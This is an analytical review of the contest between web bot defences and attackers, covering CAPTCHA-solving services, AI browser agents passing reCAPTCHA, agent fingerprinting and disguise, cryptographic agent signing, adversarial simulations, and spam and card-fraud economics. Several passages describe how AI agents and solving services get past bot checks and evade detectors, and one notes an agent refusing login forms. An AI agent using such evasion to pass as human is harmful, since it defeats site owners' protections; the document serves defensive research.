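In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested this system and three others on websites they had built. The attackers were seven commercial solving services, which return a proof of passing for a small fee, and eight AI browser agents, in which a language model operates a web browser. Each service made 100 attempts at every test it supported.

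| Defence | Services that support it | Attempts that passed |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2 | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| Cloudflare Turnstile | 6 of 7 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, easy | 2 of 7 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, hard | 2 of 7 | 58% for one service, 100% for the other |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 7 of 7 | 0–63%, average 23% |

The services passed the challenge-based tests every time, except that one had trouble with hard hCaptcha puzzles. Some took so long that people may have been solving the challenges. A test that relies on people doing a task better than bots does not protect against an attacker who hires people.

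The resistance of v3 seems to come from what it checks. Its score depends heavily on who the visitor appears to be, and a solving service working from its own machines has little of the customer's history. Turnstile examines mainly the browser and how input reaches the page, and the services always passed it. Because Turnstile also mostly works in the background, the lack of a puzzle is not enough to explain why v3 was harder to pass.

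The experiments with AI agents support this explanation. Of the agents tested as sold, only one passed v3 consistently, and it ran inside a real user's browser, signed in to an ordinary Google account. Another agent, Perplexity's Comet, refused to fill in the login forms, citing its safety policy. Ousat and colleagues then ran four agents in several browser set-ups. Without an established account, v3 gave every agent a score of 0.1, and a newly created account didn't help. When agents used an established account in its usual browser, their successful runs scored between 0.7 and 1.0.

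The choice of language model made no difference to the score. In tests with four models, the agent completed between 55% and 99% of logins, depending on the model, and every completed login scored at least 0.9. In the failed logins, the agent never submitted the form. A more capable attacker would have completed more logins but would not have scored higher, so against this defence an attacker's AI ability matters much less than the identity it can present.

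Ousat and colleagues argue that an attacker can reuse a trusted account, so the defence imposes a one-off cost and adds nothing measurable to the cost of each attempt. That holds for the hundreds of attempts they made, but abuse can involve millions. An established account bought for $10 would cost an attacker one cent per attempt if it lasted for 1,000 attempts, but 50 cents if Google stopped trusting it after 20. The researchers used an account they already had, and did not measure what one costs to acquire or how long it would stay trusted under heavy use.

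Ousat and colleagues found at least one of the four systems on 35,786 websites, and v3 made up 67% of these deployments. The true share of v3 may be lower, because they visited only landing pages and would have missed many picture tests on sign-up and payment pages.

A pass rate from one test site may not apply to another. A second study, *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026), found that even ordinary browser automation passed v3. The study used a different site and a university network with a good reputation, which may explain the contrast with the 0.1 scores in *Broken Gates*.

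### Recognising agents by how they browse

Defenders can also look for the traces that AI agents leave. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a website where visitors booked a flight, shopped and wrote in a forum. They recorded 1,000 visits by each of seven agents and 546 by 56 students. A classifier trained on typing, scrolling and mouse movement separated the agents from the students, and from one another, with almost no errors. People typed more slowly and far less evenly than any of the agents. Technical details of the browser were much less informative because several agents shared them. Cloudflare, which provides security for many websites, detected only one of the seven agents.

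The near-perfect result comes from a test with only about 109 human visits, so it warrants the same caution as results from the small test sets in spam filtering. The 56 students may also be easier to recognise as human than the general public, which includes people who dictate text or navigate with assistive software.

Fayolle and colleagues identified agents by combining signs from the network connection, the request and the browser, without watching the agents' behaviour. Two of their six agents got past every defence on the test sites, but the researchers could tell all six from human visitors. "Stealth" modes often made an agent easier to spot, because they introduced inconsistencies that a normal browser doesn't have. But the human visits came from only two computers, so the study can't show how often such a detector would mistake an unusual home computer for a bot.

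Both studies suggest that the defences in use missed available evidence, and that they failed against agents in early 2026 partly because of how they were deployed. But none of these agents had been designed to defeat the new detectors. Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* that an agent with a coordinated disguise passed every check in their own benchmark and 89% of those in an outside one, although the timing between its actions was still a clue that it was a bot.

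### Defeat, or a move to new ground

Attackers have defeated the picture test as a way to tell people from programs. They have a free tool that works most of the time, and the puzzles can't become much harder without shutting out the people they are meant to admit. The change also looks permanent, with no sign of a cycle like the one in image spam. Spammers went back to image spam when they expected filters to have stopped looking for it, but programs that have learned to read distorted words will keep that ability.

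Bot defences more broadly have moved to relying on things an attacker has to obtain, such as established accounts. A better image model can close the gap in ability between people and bots for every attacker at once, but accounts have to be built up, bought or stolen one at a time, and the defender can cancel them. Chips in payment cards have a similar advantage, since a clever criminal still doesn't have the secret key. A Google account offers much weaker protection than a chip, because millions of people get one by using the web normally and the owner can let a program control it.

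None of these experiments measures harm. A limit on tickets per customer or a fraud model at the checkout may still stop a bot that passes the test. The pass rates therefore show whether one layer of defence held, but not whether the amount of abuse has levelled off.

### The price of trusting identity

Unlike a picture test, a reputation score needs information about the visitor's past. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 users, concluded that reCAPTCHA v2's risk analysis relies mainly on tracking cookies. It called the checkbox "a complete vulnerability disguised as a security tool" and recommended retiring v2. Users lose privacy to this tracking whether or not the score stops bots.

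People with little browsing history are the most likely to be turned away. They may be new to the web or delete their cookies to avoid tracking. Plesner and colleagues warned that a purely score-based system could lock such people out of vital services, which is why many sites fall back on the picture test when the score is low.

In April 2026, Google Cloud introduced Fraud Defense, a broader platform that includes reCAPTCHA. The platform can show visitors Google's newest challenge, a QR code that they scan with a phone. Heise's *Google's new reCAPTCHA* pointed out that on Android this requires Google Play services, which Google-free versions of Android normally lack. Google describes the phone check as experimental and still offers visual and audio puzzles to people who can't complete it, so people whose phones lack Play services are not locked out.

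But a bot can choose the fallback too. Sivakorn and Gottlieb call this picture puzzle the weakest link in the chain, and they passed it with a laptop in more than nine sessions out of ten. If a site keeps the puzzle, the phone check stops only attackers who don't choose that option, but removing the puzzle excludes everyone without an approved phone. Better puzzles would once have helped, but they depend on a gap in ability between people and bots that has closed.

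Websites also have a new reason not to block every bot, because turning away an agent that is booking a flight for its owner loses a sale. The fingerprints in *FP-Agent* can show that software is operating the browser, but they don't distinguish a shopper's assistant from a ticket tout's. Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes* (2026) describe a dashboard that separates verified agents from suspected ones, and trial rules that let a site choose which visitors to challenge based on risk score or verified identity.

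### Signatures, credentials and computing charges

An emerging system called Web Bot Auth lets websites verify an agent's identity with a cryptographic signature. The agent signs part of each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature. An impostor without the key can't produce a valid signature, however capable its AI is. The site can then admit agents whose operators it trusts and hold those operators responsible for abuse.

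The signature proves who is making a request, but not what they intend. Signing is also voluntary, as Wang and colleagues stress, so a malicious operator can leave its agent unsigned and have it pose as a person. Signing therefore helps honest agents get in, but a site still needs other ways to recognise unsigned automation if it is to keep dishonest agents out. If most honest agents signed, keeping dishonest agents out would become somewhat easier, because a site could treat unsigned automation much more harshly without losing good customers.

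Proof of personhood would give each person one credential, perhaps after an identity check or a biometric scan, to show websites that a unique human is behind an account. Some designs aim to do this without revealing the person's name. An attacker who wants 10,000 accounts would then need the credentials of 10,000 people, and a better model wouldn't reduce that number. But people can sell or lend a credential, and the *Broken Gates* experiments show that a trusted identity reveals little about who is operating the browser. Proof of personhood also excludes anyone who can't or won't enrol, and gives whoever issues the credentials a great deal of power over access to the web.

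Ousat and colleagues recommend tying trust to something hard to transfer, such as a particular device whose maker can vouch for it. This would make it harder to move one trusted account between many machines, but it would also extend the exclusion that Heise described to anyone whose device the maker doesn't recognise.

The remaining approach is to let bots through but make their computers do extra work. In a proof-of-work scheme, the visitor's computer has to solve a small mathematical puzzle before the page loads. One person hardly notices the delay, but a scraper that requests millions of pages needs far more computing power. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, the proof-of-work system Anubis stopped the simplest scrapers, which can't run the necessary code, but none of the agents that used a real browser. This is unsurprising, because the tests involved only a few visits and proof of work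 is meant to deter scraping at scale. *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) raises the more serious objection that attackers with graphics processors or hijacked computers can do the work cheaply.

Instead, they propose making the agent's operator spend more on its language model. Their "reasoning gates" are word puzzles that take the model many steps to solve, and solving them cost up to 9.2 times as much as generating them. That ratio keeps the website from spending more than its visitors, but whether the expense deters an attacker depends on what each visit is worth. If a gate costs one cent to pass, it will deter a scraper who earns a tenth of a cent per page, but not a thief who expects to make $5 from a hijacked account. The expense also shrinks as language models get cheaper, unless the site makes its puzzles longer.

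When Kumar and colleagues tried the gates on a live website, an AI agent solved all of them in two to five minutes. Human participants took 11 minutes and solved only some. The gates are therefore close to a reverse CAPTCHA. A website that used them would have to let people skip the puzzles, so it would first need to know which visitors were people.

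## Simulations and experiments in which both sides learn

In most of the experiments on bot tests, the attacker adapted but the defence did not. A simulation can let the detector adapt too, for as many rounds as the researchers like, which should make the contest more even. But most published simulations still keep one side fixed or limit both to a short list of moves, and those restrictions explain much of the outcome.

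### When only the attacker learns

In *Better Safe Than Sorry*, Cresci, Petrocchi and colleagues (2019) used a genetic algorithm to evolve Twitter spambots. Such an algorithm repeatedly recombines and randomly alters candidates, keeping the changes that help. They wrote each account's history as a string of letters, one for every tweet, reply or retweet. The detector they attacked measures how long a sequence of actions the accounts in a group share. For 20,000 generations, the algorithm kept changes that brought the spambots' pattern of shared sequences closer to that of 3,474 accounts known to belong to people.

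The researchers measured detection by the F1 score, which combines the catch rate with precision, the share of flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × catch rate / (precision + catch rate)

The detector scored 0.923 against ordinary spambots. For the evolved ones, the paper's text gives an average of about 0.26, but the precision of 0.512 and catch rate of 0.210 in its results table give 0.298. Either way, the detector had become useless, since it flagged 21% of the evolved bots and 20% of the people.

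A second detector, which analyzes the content of posts, did slightly better against the evolved bots (F1 score 0.480) than against ordinary ones (0.435). It caught 36% of the bots in both cases but had fewer false positives in the test with evolved bots. The algorithm had bred the bots to match one measurement, which didn't help them evade a detector that used a different one.

The evolved bots also had an obvious flaw. Their actions were almost perfectly random, whereas people favour some actions over others. Cresci and colleagues suggested that detectors check for this randomness, but they didn't test whether the algorithm could then evolve bots with more human habits. The algorithm also didn't reward bots for delivering spam. A real spammer's account has to deliver some, which limits how closely it can imitate a person.

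In *FRAUD-RLA*, Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated card fraudster much less information. The fraudster uses reinforcement learning, so it learns by trial and error from rewards. For each stolen card, it sets the details it controls, such as the amount, and is then told only whether the payment went through. In the more realistic settings, it can't see the past payments on the card or at the shop's terminal, which the detector uses.

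The detector was either a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) or a neural network, backed by a simple rule against extreme values. Neither model retrained during the attack. The table gives the average leak rate over the first 300, 1,000 and 4,000 frauds.

| Payments | Hidden from or fixed for the attacker | Detector | First 300 | First 1,000 | First 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
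| Simulated | Nothing | Random forest | 15% | 37% | 75% |
| Simulated | Nothing | Neural network | 72% | 86% | 89% |
| Simulated | Card and terminal histories hidden | Random forest | 24% | 25% | 28% |
| Simulated | Card and terminal histories hidden | Neural network | 80% | 93% | 97% |
| Real | Half of features hidden, a quarter fixed | Random forest | 46% | 57% | 64% |
| Real | Half of features hidden, a quarter fixed | Neural network | 88% | 94% | 96% |

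The random forest caught 82% of ordinary simulated frauds and the neural network caught 81%. With the histories hidden, the random forest missed only somewhat more than its usual 18%, but the neural network missed nearly all the frauds. A standard accuracy test would not have revealed this difference.

The attacker also used up cards while learning. In the first row, 630 of the first 1,000 payments failed, and in this model a blocked payment also blocks the card. About 88% of the next 3,000 payments got through. Whether the early losses are worthwhile depends on the price of a stolen card.

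Lunghi and colleagues justify keeping the detector frozen by arguing that a fast attack could finish before the bank updates its model. Nguyen and colleagues found that fraud labels arrive slowly, so this is plausible for a criminal who can make 4,000 attempts in a day. But a criminal who needs a month would face an updated model before finishing.

*What Does the Bot Say?* (2024) uses language models both to detect social bots and to disguise them from detectors. The models were useful for both tasks, so better language models don't obviously favour attackers or defenders.

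Studies of this kind favour the attacker because they end after the attacker's move. In the invented game with two tactics, the measured leak rate would be 40% if the experiment ended just after the attacker switched tactics, and 1% if it ended after the filter responded. Neither figure predicts the leak rate in a contest that continues.

### A detector that plans for the reply

A detector can be trained to anticipate how attackers will respond to it, even when it must be deployed before they act. In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation*, Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues (2024) trained a spam filter on 2,000 early emails together with artificial spam from a simulated spammer. The spammer sees the filter and chooses how often to use each word so as to fool it. The method searches for the filter that performs best against the most damaging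 of the spammer's best replies.

They then tested the filter on real email up to 2007, and a second filter on real Amazon reviews up to 2014, without retraining either. An ordinary filter trained on the same early emails became steadily less accurate. The filter trained against a simulated spammer was generally worse than the ordinary one on email up to 2001 but better in later years. The review filters showed a similar pattern.

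The results were best when the artificial spam amounted to 5% or 7.5% of the real spam in the training set. The email filter did worst at 25% in every year but one. Benfield and colleagues think the larger amount gave the simulated spammer too much influence, so the training data no longer resembled real mail.

This test is better than most because real spammers and reviewers wrote the later messages. They had never seen this filter, though, so the study shows that the filter could handle changing messages but doesn't show that it could predict how anyone would respond to it. Performance also depended heavily on the simulated spammer's starting settings.

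### When both sides choose from a list

In *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020) study fake reviews on Yelp, a site where customers rate local businesses. The spammer has five methods of posting fakes and learns how often to use each. The defender has five existing detection programs and learns how much weight to give each program's score, but can't change the programs.

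Play ran for 50 episodes on each of three collections of reviews. In every episode, the following happened:

1. The spammer picked a method for each business it wanted to promote, and posted the fakes.
2. The defender removed the most suspicious 1% of all reviews.
3. A formula estimated how much the surviving fakes would raise each business's revenue.
4. Both sides adjusted, the spammer to increase that effect and the defender to reduce it.

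The defender's weights moved smoothly to a stable mix. The spammer soon stopped posting from newly created accounts, which had little effect on revenue, but its choice among the other four methods was still fluctuating when training ended.

The reason may be that the four remaining methods were almost equally effective. When Dou and colleagues tested each method separately against each detection program on one of the collections, the effects of these four differed by less than half a percent against four of the five programs. A spammer who gains so little from choosing the best method may keep switching among them indefinitely, and the switching makes little difference to the defender.

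This sort of convergence is more likely when the attacker has a fixed set of attacks. The defender only has to find a mix of defences that copes with five known attacks, and it learns more about them in each episode. A fixed set doesn't guarantee convergence, since Mertikopoulos and colleagues' learners cycled instead, but it means the defender never meets a new kind of attack, as spam filters did when image spam first appeared.

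Even a small change of opponent affected the results. Dou and colleagues tested the learned weights on new sets of spammer accounts, with attacks chosen evenly from the same options as before. The weights limited the harm best on two collections, but on the third, one program did better by itself. More of the spammer's accounts in that collection had long histories of reviews, and the program was good at spotting the dense clusters they formed.

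The study also shows that catch rates can be misleading. Most of the five programs could raise their catch rate from zero to 80% while barely reducing the spammer's effect on revenue, because they mainly caught fake reviews from new accounts, and most of the effect came from the few fake reviews by established reviewers.

### Equal improvement on two scales

*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) directly varies the ability of both sides. In its model, an AI scammer talks to either a real victim or a bait, which is an AI agent posing as a victim. The bait tries to keep the conversation going until the scammer reveals the bank account meant to receive the money, so that the bank can close it. This reverses the usual roles, since the scammer is the detector and the defender is the impostor.

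After each turn, the scammer sees a green, yellow or red signal, meaning the other party seems genuine, doubtful or suspicious. It updates its belief about the other party by Bayes's theorem and decides whether to continue, probe or quit. One setting, from 0 to 1, controls how clearly the signals separate baits from victims. Another controls how well the bait imitates a victim. The researchers computed strategies for each pair of settings and used the strategies to simulate 2,000 conversations.

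| Scammer's detection | Bait's mimicry | Baits that obtain an account | Scammer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22.9% | 14.8 |
| 0.10 | 0.25 | 23.3% | 13.4 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 30.0% | 16.0 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 36.7% | 18.4 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 2.4% | 13.3 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 51.8% | 20.1 |

The bait has the higher setting in rows two to four, although Satyam and colleagues describe the first four rows as improvement at an equal pace and conclude that it favours the defender. Equal settings wouldn't establish an equal pace either, because there is no reason to assume that a quarter of a point is equally hard to gain on both scales. The bait's advantage at the top of the scale is also an assumption, because the model defines perfect mimicry as leaving the scammer no evidence.

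If that assumption is right, most of the defenders in this history are at a disadvantage. In email and payments, the attacker is the impostor and the filter or bank has to detect it, so a model in which mimicry outpaces detection would favour the attacker.

The scammer doesn't lose in the "equal pace" rows either, since its average payoff rises from 14.8 to 18.4 while baits obtain more accounts. In a separate set of runs, scamming stopped being profitable only once baits made up between 55% and 60% of everyone the scammer contacted. In longer campaigns the scammer always ran out of accounts, typically within a day at the baseline settings, but in the model it has 50 accounts and can't recruit more.

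Play converged in under 50 steps for every pair of settings, but the program was designed to make it converge. At each step, it moves each side only a fifth of the way towards its best reply, to prevent oscillation. If the strategies start alternating anyway, it averages the last two and stops. Real opponents have no reason to limit their moves in this way. Dalvi and colleagues' spammer and filter, which moved all the way to their best replies each time, kept alternating.

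### A claimed floor of 93 percent

*Whetstones* (Luo, 2026) describes a contest on real software, but in the related field of malware. Luo built an adaptive malicious program and a detector that learns what normal computer activity looks like, and ran them on isolated virtual machines. The detector's hunting program searched each machine every 90 seconds and killed what it found. Variants of the malware then competed to survive over four generations.

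In the first generation, Luo used conventional rule-based defences, which raised no alerts, so every variant survived, leaving no basis for selection. In the second, the hunting program killed all nine variants. In the third, the longest-lived variant lasted just under eight minutes. For the fourth, Luo loosened two limits built into the malware and ran eight variants three times each, in ten-minute rounds. One variant survived all three runs, completed its tasks and escaped detection in all six searches.

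Luo nevertheless argues that the detector provides a floor of about 93% detection that "holds regardless of attacker adaptation". Several of the report's own results contradict this:

- The variant that survived the fourth generation went undetected.
- The floor is supposed to come from the detector's model of normal activity, but in the main test that component alone caught 0.4% of malicious events. A check on the timing of actions did most of the work, and Luo shows elsewhere that malware can evade it.
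- On public records of staged attacks, the detector caught 63% of malicious events on average, and between 23% and 42% in the stealthiest scenario.
- In the test that took the detector apart, the full version caught 93% but also flagged 24.7% of harmless events. The false positive rate of 3.84% that Luo quotes beside the 93% comes from a separate measurement on newly added machines.

If one event in a thousand were malicious, only about 0.4% of flags would be correct at that higher false positive rate. The 93% is best read as one detector's result against one malware family, at a false alarm rate few companies could handle.

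Luo also built both sides and decided which of the malware's settings could vary. Luo's report attributes the successful combination to "blind selection", but the eight variants look like a planned comparison, with an unmodified control, several partial changes and one version that combined them. The experiment again ended after the attacker's move. Luo found that the clean-up had left some processes running and proposed a fix, to be tested in a later round.

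Luo points out, more persuasively, that the detector could train repeatedly on 884,000 recorded events, while each variant had to be tested in a live ten-minute round to see whether it survived. The fraudster in *FRAUD-RLA* has the same problem, because its cards get blocked while it learns. Better learning algorithms on both sides wouldn't remove the attacker's disadvantage. But an attacker who obtained a copy of the detector could practise offline and would lose much less.

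### Last moves and free false alarms

| Study | What the detector may change | Length of play | Last move | Cost of false positives to the detector | Did play settle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci and colleagues | Nothing | 20,000 generations | Attacker | None | Not tested |
| Lunghi and colleagues | Nothing | 4,000 payments | Attacker | None | Not tested |
| Benfield and colleagues | The whole filter, once | One round | Simulated attacker | Included in training | Solved as one game |
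| Dou and colleagues | Weights on five programs | 50 episodes | Both adjust together | None, within a 1% limit | Weights did, attacks didn't |
| Satyam and colleagues | When to press on, probe or quit | Under 50 steps | Both adjust together | A lost payment | Yes, by design |
| Luo | Upgrades between some rounds | Four generations | Attacker | None | No |

In all three studies where the attacker moved last against a detector that couldn't respond, the detector did badly in the worst cases. The two studies that report stable play both restricted what the players could do, and one also damped their movements.

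False positives matter just as much. Lunghi and colleagues' random forest looks respectable on simulated payments, but its 95% precision on evenly balanced data implies that it wrongly flags about 4% of honest payments, roughly 40 times the rate Stripe gives for its own detector. A bank would have to set a higher threshold, which would let more of the attacker's payments through from the start. Dou and colleagues don't count false alarms against the detector because people check the flagged reviews, which is reasonable only while there are few to check.

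In the scambaiting model, false alarms do hurt the detector, because a scammer who quits on a real victim loses the money. The scammer therefore keeps talking to people it half suspects, which lets baits obtain the account numbers. When baits are 5% of contacts, the scammer abandons fewer than 1% of conversations and 39% of baits succeed. When they are 80%, it abandons 78% of conversations and under 4% of baits succeed. Impostors benefit from being rare, as fraudsters do among a bank's honest customers, because a strict detector would turn away too many genuine people.

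## Field studies of what attackers spend, earn and use

In the simulations, researchers made up the payoffs for spammers and fraudsters. To learn what real attackers earn and pay, researchers have taken over part of a botnet, bought pills from spammers and worked shifts solving CAPTCHAs. Most of this evidence is about spam and CAPTCHAs, with much less about card thieves.

### Twenty-eight sales from 350 million messages

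In the spring of 2008, computer scientists in California measured how many sales the Storm botnet's spam produced. Storm's owners sent orders to ordinary infected computers through a layer of relays, and the researchers ran eight of those relays. When an order to send spam came through, they replaced its link with one to their own copy of the advertised shop, which could not take payment. This let them count how many people clicked and how many tried to buy, without sending any extra spam.

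One campaign advertised an online pharmacy. In 26 days, the infected computers tried to send 347.6 million messages, and mail servers accepted roughly 82.7 million of them. The shop had 10,522 visitors, of whom 28 tried to buy something, or about one for every 12 million messages attempted. Their attempted orders totaled $2,732.

The campaign therefore brought in about 0.0008 cents per message. Spammers who rented out botnets charged about $80 per million messages, or 0.008 cents each, and the advertiser probably kept only half of each sale. A customer paying that price would have lost money, so the researchers concluded that Storm's owners were probably sending this spam for themselves. The relays handled about 1.5% of the botnet, which suggests total sales of around $7,000 a day. That estimate is based on 28 orders, and the researchers warned against applying their sales rate to other campaigns.

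Filters at the big webmail providers stopped almost all of this spam. In test accounts, about one pharmacy message in 15,000 reached the inbox at Gmail, one in 58,000 at Yahoo and none at Hotmail. The researchers also found many small mail domains that seemed to have no effective filtering, and much of the income may have come from users of those domains.

### When sending pays

A spammer profits if the leak rate (the share of messages that get past the filter) multiplied by the earnings from a delivered message exceeds the cost of sending a message. If sending a message costs 0.001 cents and a delivered message earns 0.02 cents, the break-even leak rate is 0.001/0.02, or 5%. It falls to 0.5% if AI either cuts the sending cost tenfold or makes each delivered message earn ten times as much.

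The best filters in the recent independent tests have leak rates far below 0.5%, but if a spammer can't tell which filter protects which address, their profit depends on the average leak rate. Suppose 98% of mailboxes have a filter that leaks 0.018% of spam, as Bitdefender's did in June 2026, and the other 2% have one that leaks 32%, as Rspamd's did. The average is 0.66%. Spamming these addresses would lose money at the old cost but make money at the new one, almost entirely because of the 2% with the weaker filter.

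The tenfold saving is an assumption, and it may be too high for bulk spam. Storm generated its messages from templates, so each additional message already cost almost nothing to write, and a language model doesn't make hijacked computers any cheaper. The saving could be much larger in a romance scam, where someone has to talk to each victim for weeks.

### Do better filters increase spam?

*Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy* argues that better filters lead spammers to send more. Its model treats recipients' attention as a shared resource, like a fishery. Each additional spam makes the others less likely to be read, and new spammers keep joining until the average one makes no profit. A better filter leaves less spam in the inbox, so each message that gets through is worth more to its sender, which attracts more spammers.

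A small extension of the break-even example can test this. Suppose a delivered message earns 0.02 cents in an inbox with no other spam, and that this amount falls linearly to zero as the inbox's daily spam rises to 100 messages. Spammers join or leave until sending a message earns the 0.001 cents it costs.

| Leak rate | Spam reaching each inbox per day | Spam sent to each address per day |
|---|---|---|
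| 50% | 90 | 180 |
| 20% | 75 | 375 |
| 10% | 50 | 500 |
| 6% | 17 | 278 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 |

At first, better filters increase the amount of spam sent. Once the leak rate falls below 10%, which is twice the break-even rate, further improvement reduces it, because inboxes are by then so uncrowded that removing more spam does little to help the spammer. Users receive less spam with each improvement. If the cost of sending then fell tenfold, spam under a filter with a 5% leak rate would rise from zero to 90 messages a day.

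The argument dates from when spam was still growing. Since 2009, spam's share of email has fallen while the leading filters have improved, so better filters evidently don't always mean more spam. The lower half of the table fits this decline, but other explanations would too, including spammers' loss of botnets and banks.

Harm can also hold steady because spammers enter and leave the market. Suppose the police remove 70% of the spammers in the row with a 10% leak rate. Each inbox now gets 15 spam messages a day instead of 50, and each message sent earns 0.0017 cents and costs 0.001 cents. That profit draws in new senders, or leads the remaining ones to send more, until inboxes again get 50 a day. Harm returns to its old level because the filter, the cost and the customers haven't changed. The outcome of a contest could therefore settle even if neither side's programs had learned anything.

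### Four months without McColo

Something close to this experiment happened on 11 November 2008, when two internet providers disconnected McColo, a Californian hosting company, after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation. McColo housed the servers that controlled several major botnets, which sent more than 75% of the world's spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009).

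Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009) reports that spam dropped by 70%, then rose by 156% by January, and had fully recovered by the second half of March, about four months after the shutdown. The January rise would put spam at about 77% of its earlier level.

The recovery fits the model, though new spammers don't seem to have caused it. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) found fewer spammers afterwards, even though volume had returned to its old level. Google thought that existing spammers were rebuilding, perhaps with sturdier botnets that each sent less.

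Estimates of the initial drop in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus, which saw a fall of about 60%, suspected that the lowest figures came from places that counted spam only after blocklists had removed most of it. If so, well-protected users noticed little change after the shutdown, the largest in spam's history.

Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, examined seven weeks of mail at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spam fell sharply after the shutdown, but the amount that blocklists caught fell proportionately more, so a system that relied on them alone became less effective. As with the botnet takedowns before 2012, the spam that vanished had been easier than average to stop.

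A later shutdown had a much shorter effect. In August 2009, spam fell by 38% after Real Host, a Latvian provider, went offline, but returned to normal within days, according to Virus Bulletin's *Take-down of rogue ISP sees temporary drop in spam levels* (2009). Botnet owners may have learned from the McColo shutdown to keep spare control servers. But Real Host was also smaller than McColo, and two cases are too few to establish a trend.

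### Three banks

Shutdowns like these target the part of the business that is easy to replace. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for a part that is hard to replace. They collected almost a billion links from three months of spam, visited the sites and placed more than 100 orders. One Viagra advertisement, sent by the Grum botnet, led to a shop with a Russian domain name and a web server in Brazil. The payment page was in Turkey, the bank was in Azerbaijan, and the supplier who shipped the product was in India.

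Spammers could replace most of this chain quickly. A domain name cost under a dollar when bought in bulk, and hosting started at about $30 a month. But a new account for taking card payments took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks would knowingly accept such customers. All 76 orders with payment records went through 13 banks. Levchenko and colleagues weighted the shops by how much spam advertised them and estimated that three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods.

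Card networks and brand owners soon began to act on this weakness. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 organisations that ran the shops and paid spammers a commission. Over the two years of the study, 25 of them sold drugs and 15 sold pirated software. The researchers attempted 676 orders, of which 429 succeeded, and obtained records of about 170 complaints by brand owners. A brand owner would make a test purchase, use it to identify the seller's bank account and complain to the card network. The account usually disappeared within 30 days.

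The table shows what happened to the researchers' next order after an account went out of use.

| Next order | Drugs, no complaint | Drugs, complaint | Software, no complaint | Software, complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| Never succeeded | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |
| Number of accounts | 141 | 32 | 44 | 16 |

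Complaints clearly drove sellers from one bank to another. Software sellers were also twice as likely to fail completely after a complaint, though this was only 6 accounts out of 16. Drug sellers were no more likely to stop after a complaint than without one.

McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to persistence. One software company complained about every seller and then about each new account. By late 2011, a participant in a Russian-language forum reported that all the pirated-software programs had closed, though at least two kept their banks by dropping that company's products and selling other pirated software. Complaints against drug sellers were less comprehensive, but changing banks was still expensive. A bank typically held back 10% of revenue for three to six months, and a seller who lost an account could forfeit more than $1 million.

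The surviving sellers then had to detect investigators among their customers. Some telephoned new buyers, blocked suspicious internet addresses or demanded a photo of an identity document. These checks also turned away real customers. After one program began asking for identification, a spammer who worked for it complained that only about 10% of the orders were going through.

Even without a better spam filter, a complaint reduces what a delivered message earns, which raises the break-even leak rate for everyone who sends through that program. Payment pressure is therefore plausibly part of why spam declined after 2009, although McCoy and colleagues measured sellers' bank accounts, not the volume of spam.

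### What it costs to pass a CAPTCHA

The market for CAPTCHA solving shows what attackers pay to get past a defence. In *Re: CAPTCHAs* (2010), Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues described an industry that already resold both automated solving and human labour. They argued that the obstacle CAPTCHAs posed had become more economic than technical. They concluded that a CAPTCHA "adds friction to the attacker's business model", so a site needs its more intrusive checks less often (quoted in *Economics of CAPTCHA*, 2010).

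CAPTCHAs added little friction for spammers because the workers who solved them earned so little. *Manual spam services*, a blog post by the developer of an anti-spam service, describes a site that paid $1 per 1,000 solutions, or a tenth of a cent each, and a seller who charged $9.99 for 40 spam comments, or about 25 cents each. Krebs on Security (2012) reported that workers made real money only by recruiting many others. *How Cybercriminals Bypass CAPTCHA*, from the security company F5, reports that a staff member who tried the job at a service called 2Captcha earned about 40 cents per 1,000 solutions, which works out at $1.92 for an eight-hour day.

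By 2021, software was a practical alternative to human CAPTCHA-solving services. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (2021) compared a program with five of these services on 500 puzzles each. The program was over 3.5 times as fast as the quickest service and cost almost nothing to run. It did better than two of the services and only slightly worse than the other three. *How Secure is Your Website?* (2023) found that four of five leading services still advertised human workers, and only one, CapSolver, advertised AI.

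Ousat and colleagues recorded prices and solving times at seven services in 2026. The times are for reCAPTCHA v2 and, where supported, Turnstile. The prices cover every kind of test that each service offers to solve.

| Service | Price per 1,000 solutions | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|
| CapMonster | $0.60–1.30 | 4–11 |
| Capsolver | $1.00–3.00 | 4–11 |
| 2Captcha | $1.45–2.99 | 7–14 |
| ImageTyperz | $1.80–2.10 | 40–90 |
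| BestCaptchaSolver | $1.80–3.00 | 40–90 |
| Anti-Captcha | $2.00–5.00 | 40–90 |
| AZCaptcha | $0.10–1.00 | 102–132 |

CAPTCHA-solving services have partly shifted from human workers to automation. Ousat and colleagues treat solving times under ten seconds as a sign of automation, while slower times could come from people or from real browsers. By that standard, at least two services were automated, and probably also 2Captcha, which had advertised human workers three years earlier.

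AI also hasn't made prices collapse. The fast services charge somewhat less than most of the slow ones, but the cheapest is the slowest of all. People were already solving these puzzles for a tenth of a cent or less, so AI could save attackers little. That saving would hardly matter to a criminal breaking into accounts worth several dollars each, but it matters more to someone copying web pages worth a hundredth of a cent each, for whom human solvers were too expensive.

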